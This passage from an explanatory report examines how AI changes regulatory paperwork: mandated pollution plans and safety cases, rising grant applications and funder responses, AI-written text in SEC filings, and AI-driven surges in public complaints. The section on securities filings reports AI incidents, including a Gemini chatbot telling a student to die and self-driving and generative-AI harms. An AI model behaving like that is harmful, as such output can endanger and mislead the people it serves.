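All three explanations rest mainly on case studies and interpretation, so they can help explain why an empty document passes review, but they don't show how many documents are empty.

### Laws that made factories write plans

To learn whether required plans help on average, a researcher has to compare many firms that must write them with many that don't have to. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could make this comparison because 14 US states had adopted laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce their toxic pollution. One was the Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer described.

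The study covered about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants above a certain size must report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they released to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. Bennear compared the change in releases at plants covered by a planning law with the change at plants in other states. Releases were falling across the country anyway, so a drop at the covered plants would not by itself have shown that the laws had an effect.

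Plants covered by the laws reduced their releases more and were more likely to take steps to create less pollution in the first place. Scholars of regulation usually cite a reduction of roughly 30 per cent, mostly in the first six years or so after a state passed its law. That is a large effect for a law that may leave a firm free to ignore its own plan. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also used differences in when states adopted such programmes, found strong evidence that the programmes can affect toxic releases.

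A plan can change what a factory does because its author has to collect facts that nobody had put together. A hypothetical factory, for example, buys 10 tonnes of solvent a year to clean metal parts, and its waste contractor takes away 4. Nobody asks about the other 6 until the law requires the manager to account for them, and she finds that they evaporate from open tanks. At $2,000 a tonne, the factory is losing $12,000 a year. Lids would cost $3,000, so she buys them, though the law does not require them. This would also help explain why the effect faded, since later plans can't produce the same saving once the tanks have lids.

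Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry described something similar on the railways. Senior executives had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were, while a rail inspector said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective. These are opinions, but they support the idea that the benefit depends on who does the thinking.

Bennear's result has several limits. Plants report their own releases, so a law could change the reporting as well as the pollution. A working-paper version of *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The measure of releases also counts a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a dangerous one. States that passed planning laws may have been tougher on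 pollution in other ways. Some, including Massachusetts, also gave factories technical help, and the effect of that help is hard to separate from the effect of writing a plan.

Bennear measured whether requiring factories to plan changed what they did on average. The requirement could have that effect even if no official read the plans. So even if the whole effect is real, it doesn't show that officials could tell a careful factory from a careless one by reading its plan.

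### Which failures AI changes

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The theory of costly signals can explain how a reader could learn so little from such an expensive document. Suppose, in the worked example, that a good report costs every firm 40, whether it is diligent or careless. Approval is worth 50, so both kinds of firm file, and the regulator cannot tell them apart by their reports. A consultant's fee for writing hundreds of pages is this kind of cost, because the customer pays it whether or not anyone has looked inside the aircraft.

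AI mainly reduces the work of producing documents that were already empty for this reason, but it could also make them harder to recognise. BP's spill plan for the Gulf listed walruses, copied from an Arctic plan, which let journalists show that it had gone unread. A language model asked to adapt the Arctic plan would probably remove the walruses, and an agent with internet access could check whether the expert listed in the plan was still alive. The plan would then look competent but still contain no way to stop the well. AI would also make long documents easy to produce, so a reviewer would be less likely to find the one unresolved hazard in a thousand pages.

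More could be lost in the kind of planning that Bennear studied, because writing the plans seems to have done some good there. The manager with the open tanks could give a model her purchase records and ask where the missing 6 tonnes went, and she may find the leak sooner than she would have alone. But if she asks only for a plan that meets the state's requirements, the model can fill the gap with a plausible estimate, and she never looks at the tanks. Managers in the 1990s could hire a consultant to do their thinking for them, but that cost money and usually meant that somebody visited the factory.

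Other failures had little to do with how much work the documents took to write. QinetiQ approved reports that it had not read, and the Minerals Management Service approved plans with obvious mistakes. An engineer could have compared the Nimrod's estimated leak rate with its maintenance records in an afternoon, and an AI system could have done it in minutes. Nobody made the comparison because the people responsible already believed the aircraft was safe.

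## What has AI done to grant applications?

The effort of writing a grant application used to deter some people from applying. If AI has weakened that filter, research funders should be among the first to notice, because applying is voluntary. Applications have risen steeply, but AI is only one of several things that changed in the same years.

### How far the numbers have risen

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 funders for a 2026 article in *Nature*. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications to these funders rose by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 they were 57 per cent above the 2022 level. Most of the growth therefore came in 2025, when applications increased by about a third.

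The increase in applications since 2022 ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Both schemes are for early-career researchers, who could all use the same chatbots, so something besides the arrival of AI must explain the difference.

Wilsdon thinks AI probably accounts for a significant part of the rise, because the rise began soon after ChatGPT appeared. But he and Rees accepted in the *Nature* article that nobody can yet pinpoint whether or how AI changed the volume of applications, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Wilsdon has since said that early figures for 2026 suggest even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026).

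### What else could have raised them

Tighter funding is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the rise in applications. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that tighter finances in Britain have left fewer opportunities in some areas and put more pressure on researchers to win the grants that remain. Lower success rates can lead researchers to apply more often, which lowers success rates further. A researcher who wants an even chance of winning at least one grant has to send about five applications when one in eight succeeds, and about 14 when one in twenty does. So a cut in funding can raise the number of applications without AI, though AI makes it easier for researchers to send more.

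The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers' own projects in every field, publishes enough detail to test some other explanations. Its Starting Grants are for people who finished their doctorates fairly recently. The 2021 call drew 4,056 applications, according to ResearchConnect's *Application Rates Increase by 24% for First ERC Starting Grants* (2021). The 2025 call drew slightly fewer, 3,928, although ChatGPT had been available to researchers for well over a year. Applications then rose to 4,807 for the 2026 call and 7,710 for the 2027 call.

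The last jump, of 60 per cent, followed a change in the eligibility rules. The ERC had just opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their doctorates, including those who had only just finished, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). Previously, applicants had to be between two and seven years past their doctorates. Applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by only 3.9 per cent in the call that closed in August 2026 (ERC, 2026). Senior scientists may use AI less than junior ones, but a gap that wide suggests that the new eligibility rule, rather than AI, produced much of the jump.

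Even so, Advanced Grant applications had grown by 37 per cent over two years, and Starting Grant applications rose to 4,807 before the rule changed. Applicants from abroad explain little of the Starting Grant rise. According to the ERC, the number based in the United States rose from 116 to 169, an increase that accounts for only 53 of the 879 extra applications. AI could explain much of the rest, but large swings also happened before it was available. Science|Business' *ERC records increase in grant applications* (2020) reported a 42 per cent rise in Advanced Grant applications in one year, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

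Funders could test these explanations against records they already hold. If a wider eligibility rule caused the rise, most of the extra applications should come from people who could not have applied before. If AI caused it, applications should also have risen in schemes whose budgets and rules stayed the same, the same people should be applying more often, and the extra proposals should contain more traces of AI writing than the rest. A total such as 57 per cent can't distinguish between these causes, because each would raise it.

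### AI use in American proposals

Funders keep unsuccessful proposals confidential, so researchers cannot normally check them for traces of AI. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained proposals from two large American research universities, including unsuccessful and pending ones. About 1,600 had gone to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Their requested start dates ran from 2021 to 2025. Qian and colleagues also analysed the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants the two agencies had awarded.

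The researchers estimated AI use from word patterns. They took abstracts from 2021, before language models were in wide use among researchers, and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, reduce each one to bullet points and then expand it again. This gave them human and AI abstracts for the same projects, so they could count how often each word appeared in each set.

As an invented example, suppose the word "underscores" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 10 per cent of AI ones. If it appears in 2.8 per cent of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, the best guess is that AI reworked a fifth of those sentences, since four fifths of 1 plus one fifth of 10 is 2.8. Qian and colleagues did this for many words at once, choosing the share of AI sentences that made the whole text most probable.

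The estimated share was roughly flat until late 2022 and then climbed sharply. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI had apparently shaped about 10 to 15 per cent of the sentences. The method examines only the wording of abstracts, so it would not detect AI use by a researcher who got her idea from a chatbot and wrote it up herself.

Qian and colleagues then measured how much each project differed from those the agency had recently funded. They used a program that turns scientific abstracts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for abstracts on similar subjects. For each abstract, they calculated the average distance between its list and those of all the projects the agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked the results from 0 (most familiar) to 100 (most unusual).

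The study compared each investigator's proposals with one another. A simple comparison of heavy and light users of AI would have been misleading, because cautious people might both use AI more and propose safer projects. If a biologist sent NIH three proposals, one of them with clear signs of AI, the study tested whether that one was more familiar than her other two. It also adjusted for the year, the field and the amount of money.

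Among NSF awards, high rather than low AI use by an investigator (the 75th percentile rather than the 25th) was associated with a project about 5 points closer to recently funded work. Among NIH awards, the difference was about 4 points. The confidential proposals showed a link in the same direction. At NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. NIH grants with high AI use also led to about 5 per cent more papers in the first year or two, but not to detectably more highly cited ones.

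Neither the link with funding nor the link with papers appeared at NSF. The sample of NSF proposals is less than half the size of the NIH one, so a modest link with funding could have gone unnoticed. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the missing link with papers, because Qian and colleagues looked for that link in the much larger set of public awards. They suggest that NIH reviewers may prefer incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and that AI helps proposals fit this pattern, but they did not test the idea.

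All of these results are correlations, though the Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presents one of them as causal. A biologist may write her daring proposal by hand because she cares about it, and leave the routine one to a chatbot. The kind of project would then determine whether she used AI, so comparing her own proposals with each other would not isolate AI's effect.

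Writing style does not seem to explain the link between AI use and familiar projects, because the AI versions of the 2021 abstracts were about as unusual as the originals. But the link depends somewhat on how AI use is measured, and it was no longer statistically significant when Qian and colleagues rebuilt their measure with a Gemini model instead of GPT-3.5. They think this is because applicants in 2023 mostly used ChatGPT, which would have produced different wording from Gemini's.

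### Can reviewers still tell good proposals from weak ones?

Grant reviewers agree with one another only weakly. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) examined the scores of 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. On a scale where 1 means that two people rank the applications identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated, the average agreement was 0.24 between reviewers and 0.38 between members of the panels that make the final ranking. So reviewers can tell proposals apart to some extent, but their scores were imprecise even before AI.

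Rees argues that AI has made it harder for funding panels to choose among proposals through "quality compression". When everyone can get good writing, the weakest proposals improve while the best stay the same. Times Higher Education reported that 5 per cent of applications fell below the threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20 per cent in 2018. If a funder's applications rose from 100 to 157 while the share rejected at this stage fell from 20 to 5 per cent, its panel would have to choose among about 149 proposals instead of 80, usually with the same money.

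This drop could mean people with sound ideas are explaining them better, or that weak ideas now read like sound ones. The threshold can't show which, because reviewers apply it to the text. The comparison also starts four years before ChatGPT's release, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with AI.

NIH grants with more AI use in their abstracts produced slightly more papers, which is some evidence against the idea that AI helps weak projects get past reviewers. The evidence is limited because researchers who use AI to write proposals probably use it to write papers too, so the extra papers may only show that they write faster. Qian and colleagues also could not see what the rejected projects would have achieved.

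A better test would be whether reviewers' scores predict later results as well as they did before 2022, for both rejected and successful applicants. Galdin and Silbert could make a similar before-and-after comparison for freelance coders because the jobs were short. The value of research takes years to assess, so funders would learn the answer late. They could get an earlier, partial answer by having a model rewrite some old, unsuccessful proposals and seeing whether a panel scores the new versions higher.

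Part of the problem may be what reviewers look for. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One wants to study a system in a language with few speakers and would have to spend her first year building a dataset. The other wants to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. But if panels always choose this way, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Qian and colleagues suspect something similar about NIH. If reviewers reward readiness and familiarity, a tool that makes proposals look ready and familiar will help its users, whether or not their questions are more important.

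### Caps and bans at NIH

In July 2025, NIH announced a policy (NOT-OD-25-132) that took effect that September. It limits each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year. NIH also refuses to consider applications that AI has "substantially developed", in whole or in part. If it detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, disallow costs or terminate the grant. Researchers may still use AI for limited help.

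NIH introduced its cap partly because it had evidence that AI had enabled principal investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, according to its policy (NIH, 2025). Only 1.3 per cent of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), so the cap stops extreme cases and affects few other applicants. But it would not stop a general rise. If 1,000 researchers who used to send one application a year each start sending two, the total doubles and nobody comes near the limit.

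The cap is still in force. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* applies it to deadlines up to May 2027, with exceptions for certain training and conference grants.

The rule on AI-written proposals is harder to defend. The policy does not define "substantially developed", so a researcher who drafts with AI and then revises heavily can't be sure whether her proposal is allowed. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans impossible to enforce because attempts to detect AI writing produce too many false accusations. If they are right, the rule mostly burdens the applicants who obey it. NSF's policy is milder. It encourages but does not require applicants to disclose their use of AI, and holds them responsible for whatever they submit.

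### The European Research Council's retreat

The ERC tried to limit repeat applications. *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026), an open letter dated 16 April 2026, described 91 panels that each meet twice a year in Brussels. The panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now had more than 250. The ERC had already enlarged the panels and asked researchers to apply only when they were ready, but neither measure had helped enough.

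The ERC already made unsuccessful applicants wait to reapply. Applicants who received the lowest grade, C, at the first stage had to miss the next two annual calls, and those who received a B had to miss one. Leptin announced that each ban would last a year longer.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter asking the ERC to reconsider. Critics feared that the plan would "discourage bold ideas", according to Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026). A researcher who risks three years of exclusion has good reason to submit something safe. The plan also raised a question of fairness, since countries in Central and Eastern Europe win far fewer ERC grants. Delta's *No stricter rules for European research grant applications* pointed out that Dutch researchers have had years of practice applying to their national funder. Longer bans would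 most hurt researchers who are still learning to write proposals.

Science|Business reported that the signatories suggested a two-stage process, in which more applicants would drop out before submitting a full proposal. This would save panels some reading, but a short first application would also be easier to write, with or without AI.

On 29 April, less than two weeks after Leptin's letter, the ERC (2026) withdrew the longer bans for its grants to individual researchers. It kept wider restrictions only for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups. A low grade in the ERC's main individual schemes now also keeps a researcher out of the 2027 Synergy competition.

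The 2027 programme, which opened in July 2026, has a new rule that an applicant may normally submit only one proposal, according to *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. But the programme also widened eligibility for Starting Grants, and its first call drew a record 7,710 applications. At most 373 grants are available, so fewer than one applicant in twenty can succeed. The ERC has not yet said who may apply in 2028.

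AERG, an association of ERC grant holders, argues that only a much larger budget will solve the problem. Enough money to double the number of Starting Grants would make up for one year's growth in applications. About 9.7 per cent of the latest applicants would then succeed, slightly more than the 8.8 per cent of the year before.

### Lotteries and review by fellow applicants

Rees and Wilsdon expect reviewers to face so many good applications that they will have to make "largely arbitrary choices". A lottery makes such choices openly and with little effort. In 2021 the Swiss National Science Foundation began drawing lots between proposals that its panels could not rank one above another. In 2022 the British Academy began choosing its small research grants at random from the applications that passed a quality check.

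Lotteries have two weaknesses when applications are easy to produce. They still need a first check, which reviewers usually base on the written proposal, and they reward volume. If 1,000 applications pass the check and there are 100 grants, a researcher with one application has a 10 per cent chance of a grant, while a researcher with five has a 41 per cent chance of at least one. A funder that draws lots therefore needs a cap on applications per researcher, like NIH's. Panel members also agree to some extent on which proposals are better, and a lottery over too wide a range of proposals would ignore that information.

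Another option is to make applicants review one another's proposals, as the ALMA radio observatory in Chile began doing for most requests for telescope time in 2021. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of applications. Reviewing also restores some of the effort that AI has removed from applying. If a proposal takes five hours to write with AI, and its author must spend two hours reviewing each of ten others, applying takes 25 hours. Unlike the welfare "ordeals" that Nichols and Zeckhauser described, the 20 hours of reviewing produce something the funder needs.

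Applicants could mark down their rivals, but a funder can reduce this risk by sending each applicant proposals from a group she isn't competing with. It is harder to stop her from giving all ten to a chatbot, which would remove most of the effort again and leave the funder with reviews that nobody had thought about. Wilsdon expects reviewers of every kind to use the same tools as applicants. The organisers of a cybersecurity competition funded by UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, let AI alone reject half the bids, but promised to reassess them after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

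### Judging people by their past work

Rees and Wilsdon would like funders to rely less on the written proposal and more on the research team and its track record. They suggest using AI to profile each applicant, looking at things such as the influence of her publications and the range of her methods, and to check whether her record fits the claims in her application. So far this is only a suggestion, but it resembles what employers on Freelancer.com did once they stopped trusting tailored letters.

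A record of finished work is harder to invent than a plan, but AI can still affect it. Qian and colleagues found that high AI use at NIH was associated with more papers but not with more highly cited ones, so a funder that only counted publications could again reward AI use. To avoid this, the funder would have to read some of the papers, or at least look at how other scientists used them.

Relying on track records also favours people who have already had funding. A researcher who wins a grant can hire assistants, publish more and enter the next competition with a better record than an equally able colleague who narrowly missed out. RoRI warns of this danger, particularly for early-career researchers, under-represented groups and new fields. Rees would judge people by what can reasonably be expected at their career stage, but for some applicants that is very little. The ERC's Starting Grants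 are now open to people who have only just finished their doctorates, and a panel that gave less weight to their proposals would have to rely mostly on an interview.

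## What has AI done to the filings and complaints regulators receive?

Listed companies must file annual reports no matter how hard they are to write, so AI adds little to the number of reports, though it can change what companies put in them. Complaints from the public are voluntary, so their number can rise when AI makes them easier to write. Complaints can also alert officials to things that companies have left out of their filings.

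### AI text in company reports

The best evidence on company filings comes from the United States. Companies with publicly traded shares must describe their main risks to investors in public reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so researchers can compare these "risk factors" from before and after ChatGPT. Researchers have to use software that detects AI writing because, as Controllers Council reported, no rule specifically requires companies to say whether AI helped compile their financial reports.

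In Esade's *When AI writes risk*, the accounting researcher Giulia Redigolo describes a study with Niccolò Marcarini of more than 5 million sentences from risk factors filed between 2019 and 2024. Sentences that software flagged as AI-generated increased by 38 per cent after ChatGPT's release. That increase is measured from the level before the release, when most flagged sentences were presumably false alarms. It is not the share of the text that AI wrote.

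AI's actual share was probably much smaller. Researchers ran a commercial detector over five kinds of company disclosure, including risk factors and earnings press releases, and estimated that AI had written at most 4.5 per cent of the new text in 2024. Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, also found a significant increase in AI-like text around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. The share is probably higher today, because companies have had two years since these estimates to adopt better models.

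Redigolo and Marcarini found that risk sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised and less specific to the company. In the minutes after a company filed such a section, investors traded less and the share price reacted more weakly. Redigolo suggests that standard language makes news harder to spot, or that investors have stopped reading such sections closely. But companies whose risks have not changed may be more willing to leave the section to AI, and their risk sections would prompt little trading whoever wrote them, because they contain little news.

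*More Than Human*, which covers company earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, reports that AI-generated language was widespread and rather positive in tone, but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to do so used less of it. However, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies draft their filings so that investors' AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information.

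### What 307 AI incidents left in securities filings

A company's risk section can be accurate and still omit what readers most need to know. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often this happens after a company's AI system goes wrong. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports, to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

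Chincholikar and Chawla sorted the incidents by what the company reported. Suppose a company's self-driving car injures a cyclist. The company might describe the collision in its next report, or mention only the lawsuit that followed. It might give a generic warning that its automated vehicles could injure people, which matches both the technology and the harm. Or it might warn that new rules could delay its automated vehicles, which matches the technology but not the harm.

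| Most specific thing in the company's filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence of the incident | 3 |
| A generic warning matching both the technology and the harm | 84 |
| Generic language matching only one of them | 194 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies specifically identified only four of the 307 incidents. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed disclosures.

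Most of the incidents in the filings had cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car business. None of the sample's 57 generative AI errors or 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in the filings, even as a lawsuit. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three quarters of the sample, so the result mostly describes large technology companies.

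Leaving an incident out of a filing may be lawful. US companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's mistake can hurt somebody badly without affecting the company's finances. News coverage had also made some of the incidents well known.

The study also does not show that AI wrote the generic text, because Chincholikar and Chawla did not examine how companies drafted their filings. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites research from 2017 showing that American annual reports were already growing longer and more repetitive. Chincholikar and Chawla found no change over the years in how often companies disclosed incidents, but with only seven disclosures they could have detected only a large change. The study does show how generic text can hide a specific fact. An investor could read that automated vehicles might injure someone without learning that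 one already had.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked an easier question about 1,901 incidents: whether the company had disclosed that type of risk at all. In half of the incidents, the company had disclosed it neither beforehand nor in its next regular report. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings before and after the incident covered that type of risk. But the filings did not mention the type of risk involved when, in the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Across the sample, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to news or democracy. The two studies use some of the same incident records, so they are not fully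 independent.

Allmendinger and colleagues also report that companies that warned of cybersecurity risk used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, which made the warning useful to investors. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include the warning whether or not they were especially exposed, and it became a weaker predictor of breaches. The same may be happening with AI warnings. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual reports, describes many such warnings as vague and generic. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) reports that passages about AI in SEC filings grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI in actual use grew only threefold.

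### Filings that nobody has measured

Banks' reports of suspicious transactions are a likely place for AI to do harm, since Takáts's model predicts that reports are less informative when they become easier to file but not to check. Austrac, Australia's financial intelligence agency, has met several banks to urge more careful use of AI and reportedly reprimanded a major bank in private, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*. Austrac's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports. In the United States, Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase filings dramatically.

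These are a warning and a forecast, and there seems to be no published estimate of how many suspicious-activity reports AI has written in either country. A count of all reports would not show AI's effect either. Thomson Reuters notes that a few large institutions file most of the American reports, so a change of practice at one big bank could look like a national trend. The official count also leaves out continuing and amended reports, which would add about 20 per cent.

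AI use in environmental assessments and drug applications also appears to be unmeasured. Companies sometimes announce that they are drafting regulatory documents with AI, as some nuclear developers have done with licence applications, but these announcements do not show how common the practice is. Many environmental assessments are public, so researchers could look for AI's word patterns in them, as Qian and colleagues did in grant abstracts. Drug applications are largely confidential, so the agencies that receive them would probably have to measure AI use themselves.

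### Eighty-four surges in public services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what the public submits. It defines flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and seriously strains the service. It counts ordinary chatbots as AI agents if they can use tools such as web search.

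The study covered 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. An AI model with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected. A service entered the final collection only if there was a specific way AI could make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. AI models did much of the research on each candidate, and a person checked every case that went into the collection.

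Only 84 cases in 11 countries met all three conditions. The third condition excluded the most candidates, and a service could fail it simply because nobody had publicly blamed AI, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI has flooded about 4 per cent of government services.

Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases (90 per cent) and more numerous in 50 (60 per cent); both happened in 42. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Nineteen cases concerned courts and legal services, and ten concerned complaints and reports to regulators. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 per cent rise in new court cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

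In 87 per cent of cases, people had used AI to write legally sophisticated text and then handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. This may be partly because officials notice a 4,000-page letter but can't distinguish a short online form completed by an agent from any other.

Most people involved seemed to be acting in good faith. Exceptions included Brazilians who applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised groups that challenged American voters' registrations in bulk.

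Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data cannot prove that AI caused any of these surges. Changes in policy and the economy also affect how many people use a service. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and in some of them requests were already rising before ChatGPT. They argue that it would be odd for officials in so many countries and services to independently make the same mistake of attributing the surges to AI. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but officials read the same news about AI, and some benefit from that explanation. Australia's government, for example, cited a wave of AI-generated requests for official documents when it was considering charging fees for them, a claim that may be right but is not a measurement.

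Later reports from individual bodies have the same weakness. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which settles workplace disputes, estimates that its workload grew by 70 per cent in three years. It attributes this partly to AI, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*, but "partly" could mean a small share of the growth or most of it.

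### How governments responded

In 56 per cent of the cases, governments had responded explicitly to the surge. They introduced AI tools in 21, made it harder to submit in 14, and redesigned part of the service in 13. Others only published advice on using AI.

Most of the AI tools handled only one step each. Some in Britain analysed the sentiment of large numbers of comments on local planning, and others in Brazil helped detect fake medical certificates. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on an energy plan. In the Netherlands, a legal change stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. The redesigns were also small. South Korea, for instance, introduced a way to check whether the case numbers in court documents were genuine.

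*The New Pro Se* (2026), which covers people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, hints that standard forms could help. After generative AI became widely available, the net increase in complaints with signs of AI drafting was 13.9 per cent among those in free text, but only 4.3 per cent among those on a standard form. A form leaves less room for AI to add pages of argument, but it also gives researchers less text in which to detect AI, so the real difference may be smaller.

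Schmitz and colleagues thought the government measures appeared to work, although they did not test this. Blocking submissions reduces their number, but it may also exclude people with something useful to say. German and Japanese authorities also dismissed consultation responses in batches, which saves staff time but carries the same risk.

They judge the strain so far to be moderate, and less than some earlier mass comment campaigns caused. They expect the most trouble where a successful request brings money and the difficulty of applying has kept demand down, as in courts and tax offices. If they are right, a chemical safety regulator is at less risk than a benefits office, because a neighbour who reports a smell of chlorine is not seeking a payment.

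### Complaints about American financial companies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards consumers' complaints about banks, lenders and other financial companies to the company concerned, and publishes many of them in a database. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 of these complaints, from January 2022 to August 2024.

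*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) also reports these results. In text written before ChatGPT's release, the method wrongly attributed about 1.5 per cent to AI. The estimate rose to 15.3 per cent by August 2023 and levelled off at 17.7 per cent over the following year. The true share may be higher, since the method cannot reliably detect AI text that people have edited heavily.

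The bureau's annual totals rose from about 1.3 million complaints in 2022 to more than 3 million in 2024. AI drafting can explain only a small part of this. Even if 17.7 per cent of complaints were written with AI, and none of those people would have complained without it, AI would have raised the total by only about 22 per cent (17.7 extra complaints for every 82.3 others). The actual total more than doubled. AI's share also hardly changed between August 2023 and August 2024, while complaints kept rising steeply.

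This estimate is not a firm upper limit, because a chatbot can tell someone that the bureau exists and leave her to write the complaint herself. The database also includes only the written accounts that consumers agreed to publish. But the increase has other plausible causes. Most of the extra complaints concerned credit reports, and some may have come from credit-repair businesses, which can send standard letters for many customers without AI. Consumers may also have found more errors in their reports or learned that they could complain.

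### Slower answers and complaints that would not otherwise exist

Reports from outside a company matter more when its own filings are generic. Companies had not specifically identified the 303 incidents, and Chincholikar and Chawla knew about them only because somebody else had made them public. If AI helps more people report such incidents, regulators could learn a great deal, provided they have time to read the reports.

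Suppose a regulator receives 100 complaints a month, 10 of them about serious hazards, and has just enough staff to read them all. AI then raises the total to 200 a month, of which 16 are serious. If the staff still read 100 a month in order of arrival, they will reach about eight serious complaints a month instead of ten. After six months there will be 600 unread complaints, and a new one will wait six months to be read. With twice as many staff, the regulator would find all 16, including six that nobody would have sent without AI.

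Longer complaints do similar damage even if their number stays the same. If each of the original 100 took twice as long to read, the staff would get through 50 a month and find five of the ten serious ones. According to CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, Britain's Information Commissioner has described requests for official documents that often misquote the law and need clarification before they can be answered. The sender may be fully entitled to the document, but AI has made the request harder to answer.

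Many valid complaints probably go unwritten when complaining is difficult. Schmitz and colleagues cite Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33 per cent after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services. Residents had presumably noticed broken street lights before but hadn't thought them worth a phone call.

There is much less evidence on the quality of the extra requests. German claimants now challenge refusals of benefits more often, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chance of winning has increased. The extra cases could still be worth the courts' time. Suppose 30 per cent of claimants used to win. If the same share still wins, a rise from 1,000 cases to 1,550 means that 465 people receive money they were owed, instead of 300. If all the extra cases were hopeless, the success rate would have fallen to about 19 per cent. The courts could check their own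 records to see whether the rate has fallen.

So far, the harms officials have reported are mainly overwork, slower decisions and requests for larger budgets. A buried warning would be harder to notice, because an office that has not read a complaint about a leaking valve may learn of the leak only after an accident.

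## Can AI write a safety case for a nuclear plant or a medical device?

AI can already draft much of the text that a nuclear regulator expects, and in three recent American trials it did so within hours or days. In each trial it worked mainly from safety analysis that engineers had already done. The trials therefore mostly tested writing, and they provide very little evidence about whether AI can find a hazard that nobody has noticed.

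### How a safety case is built

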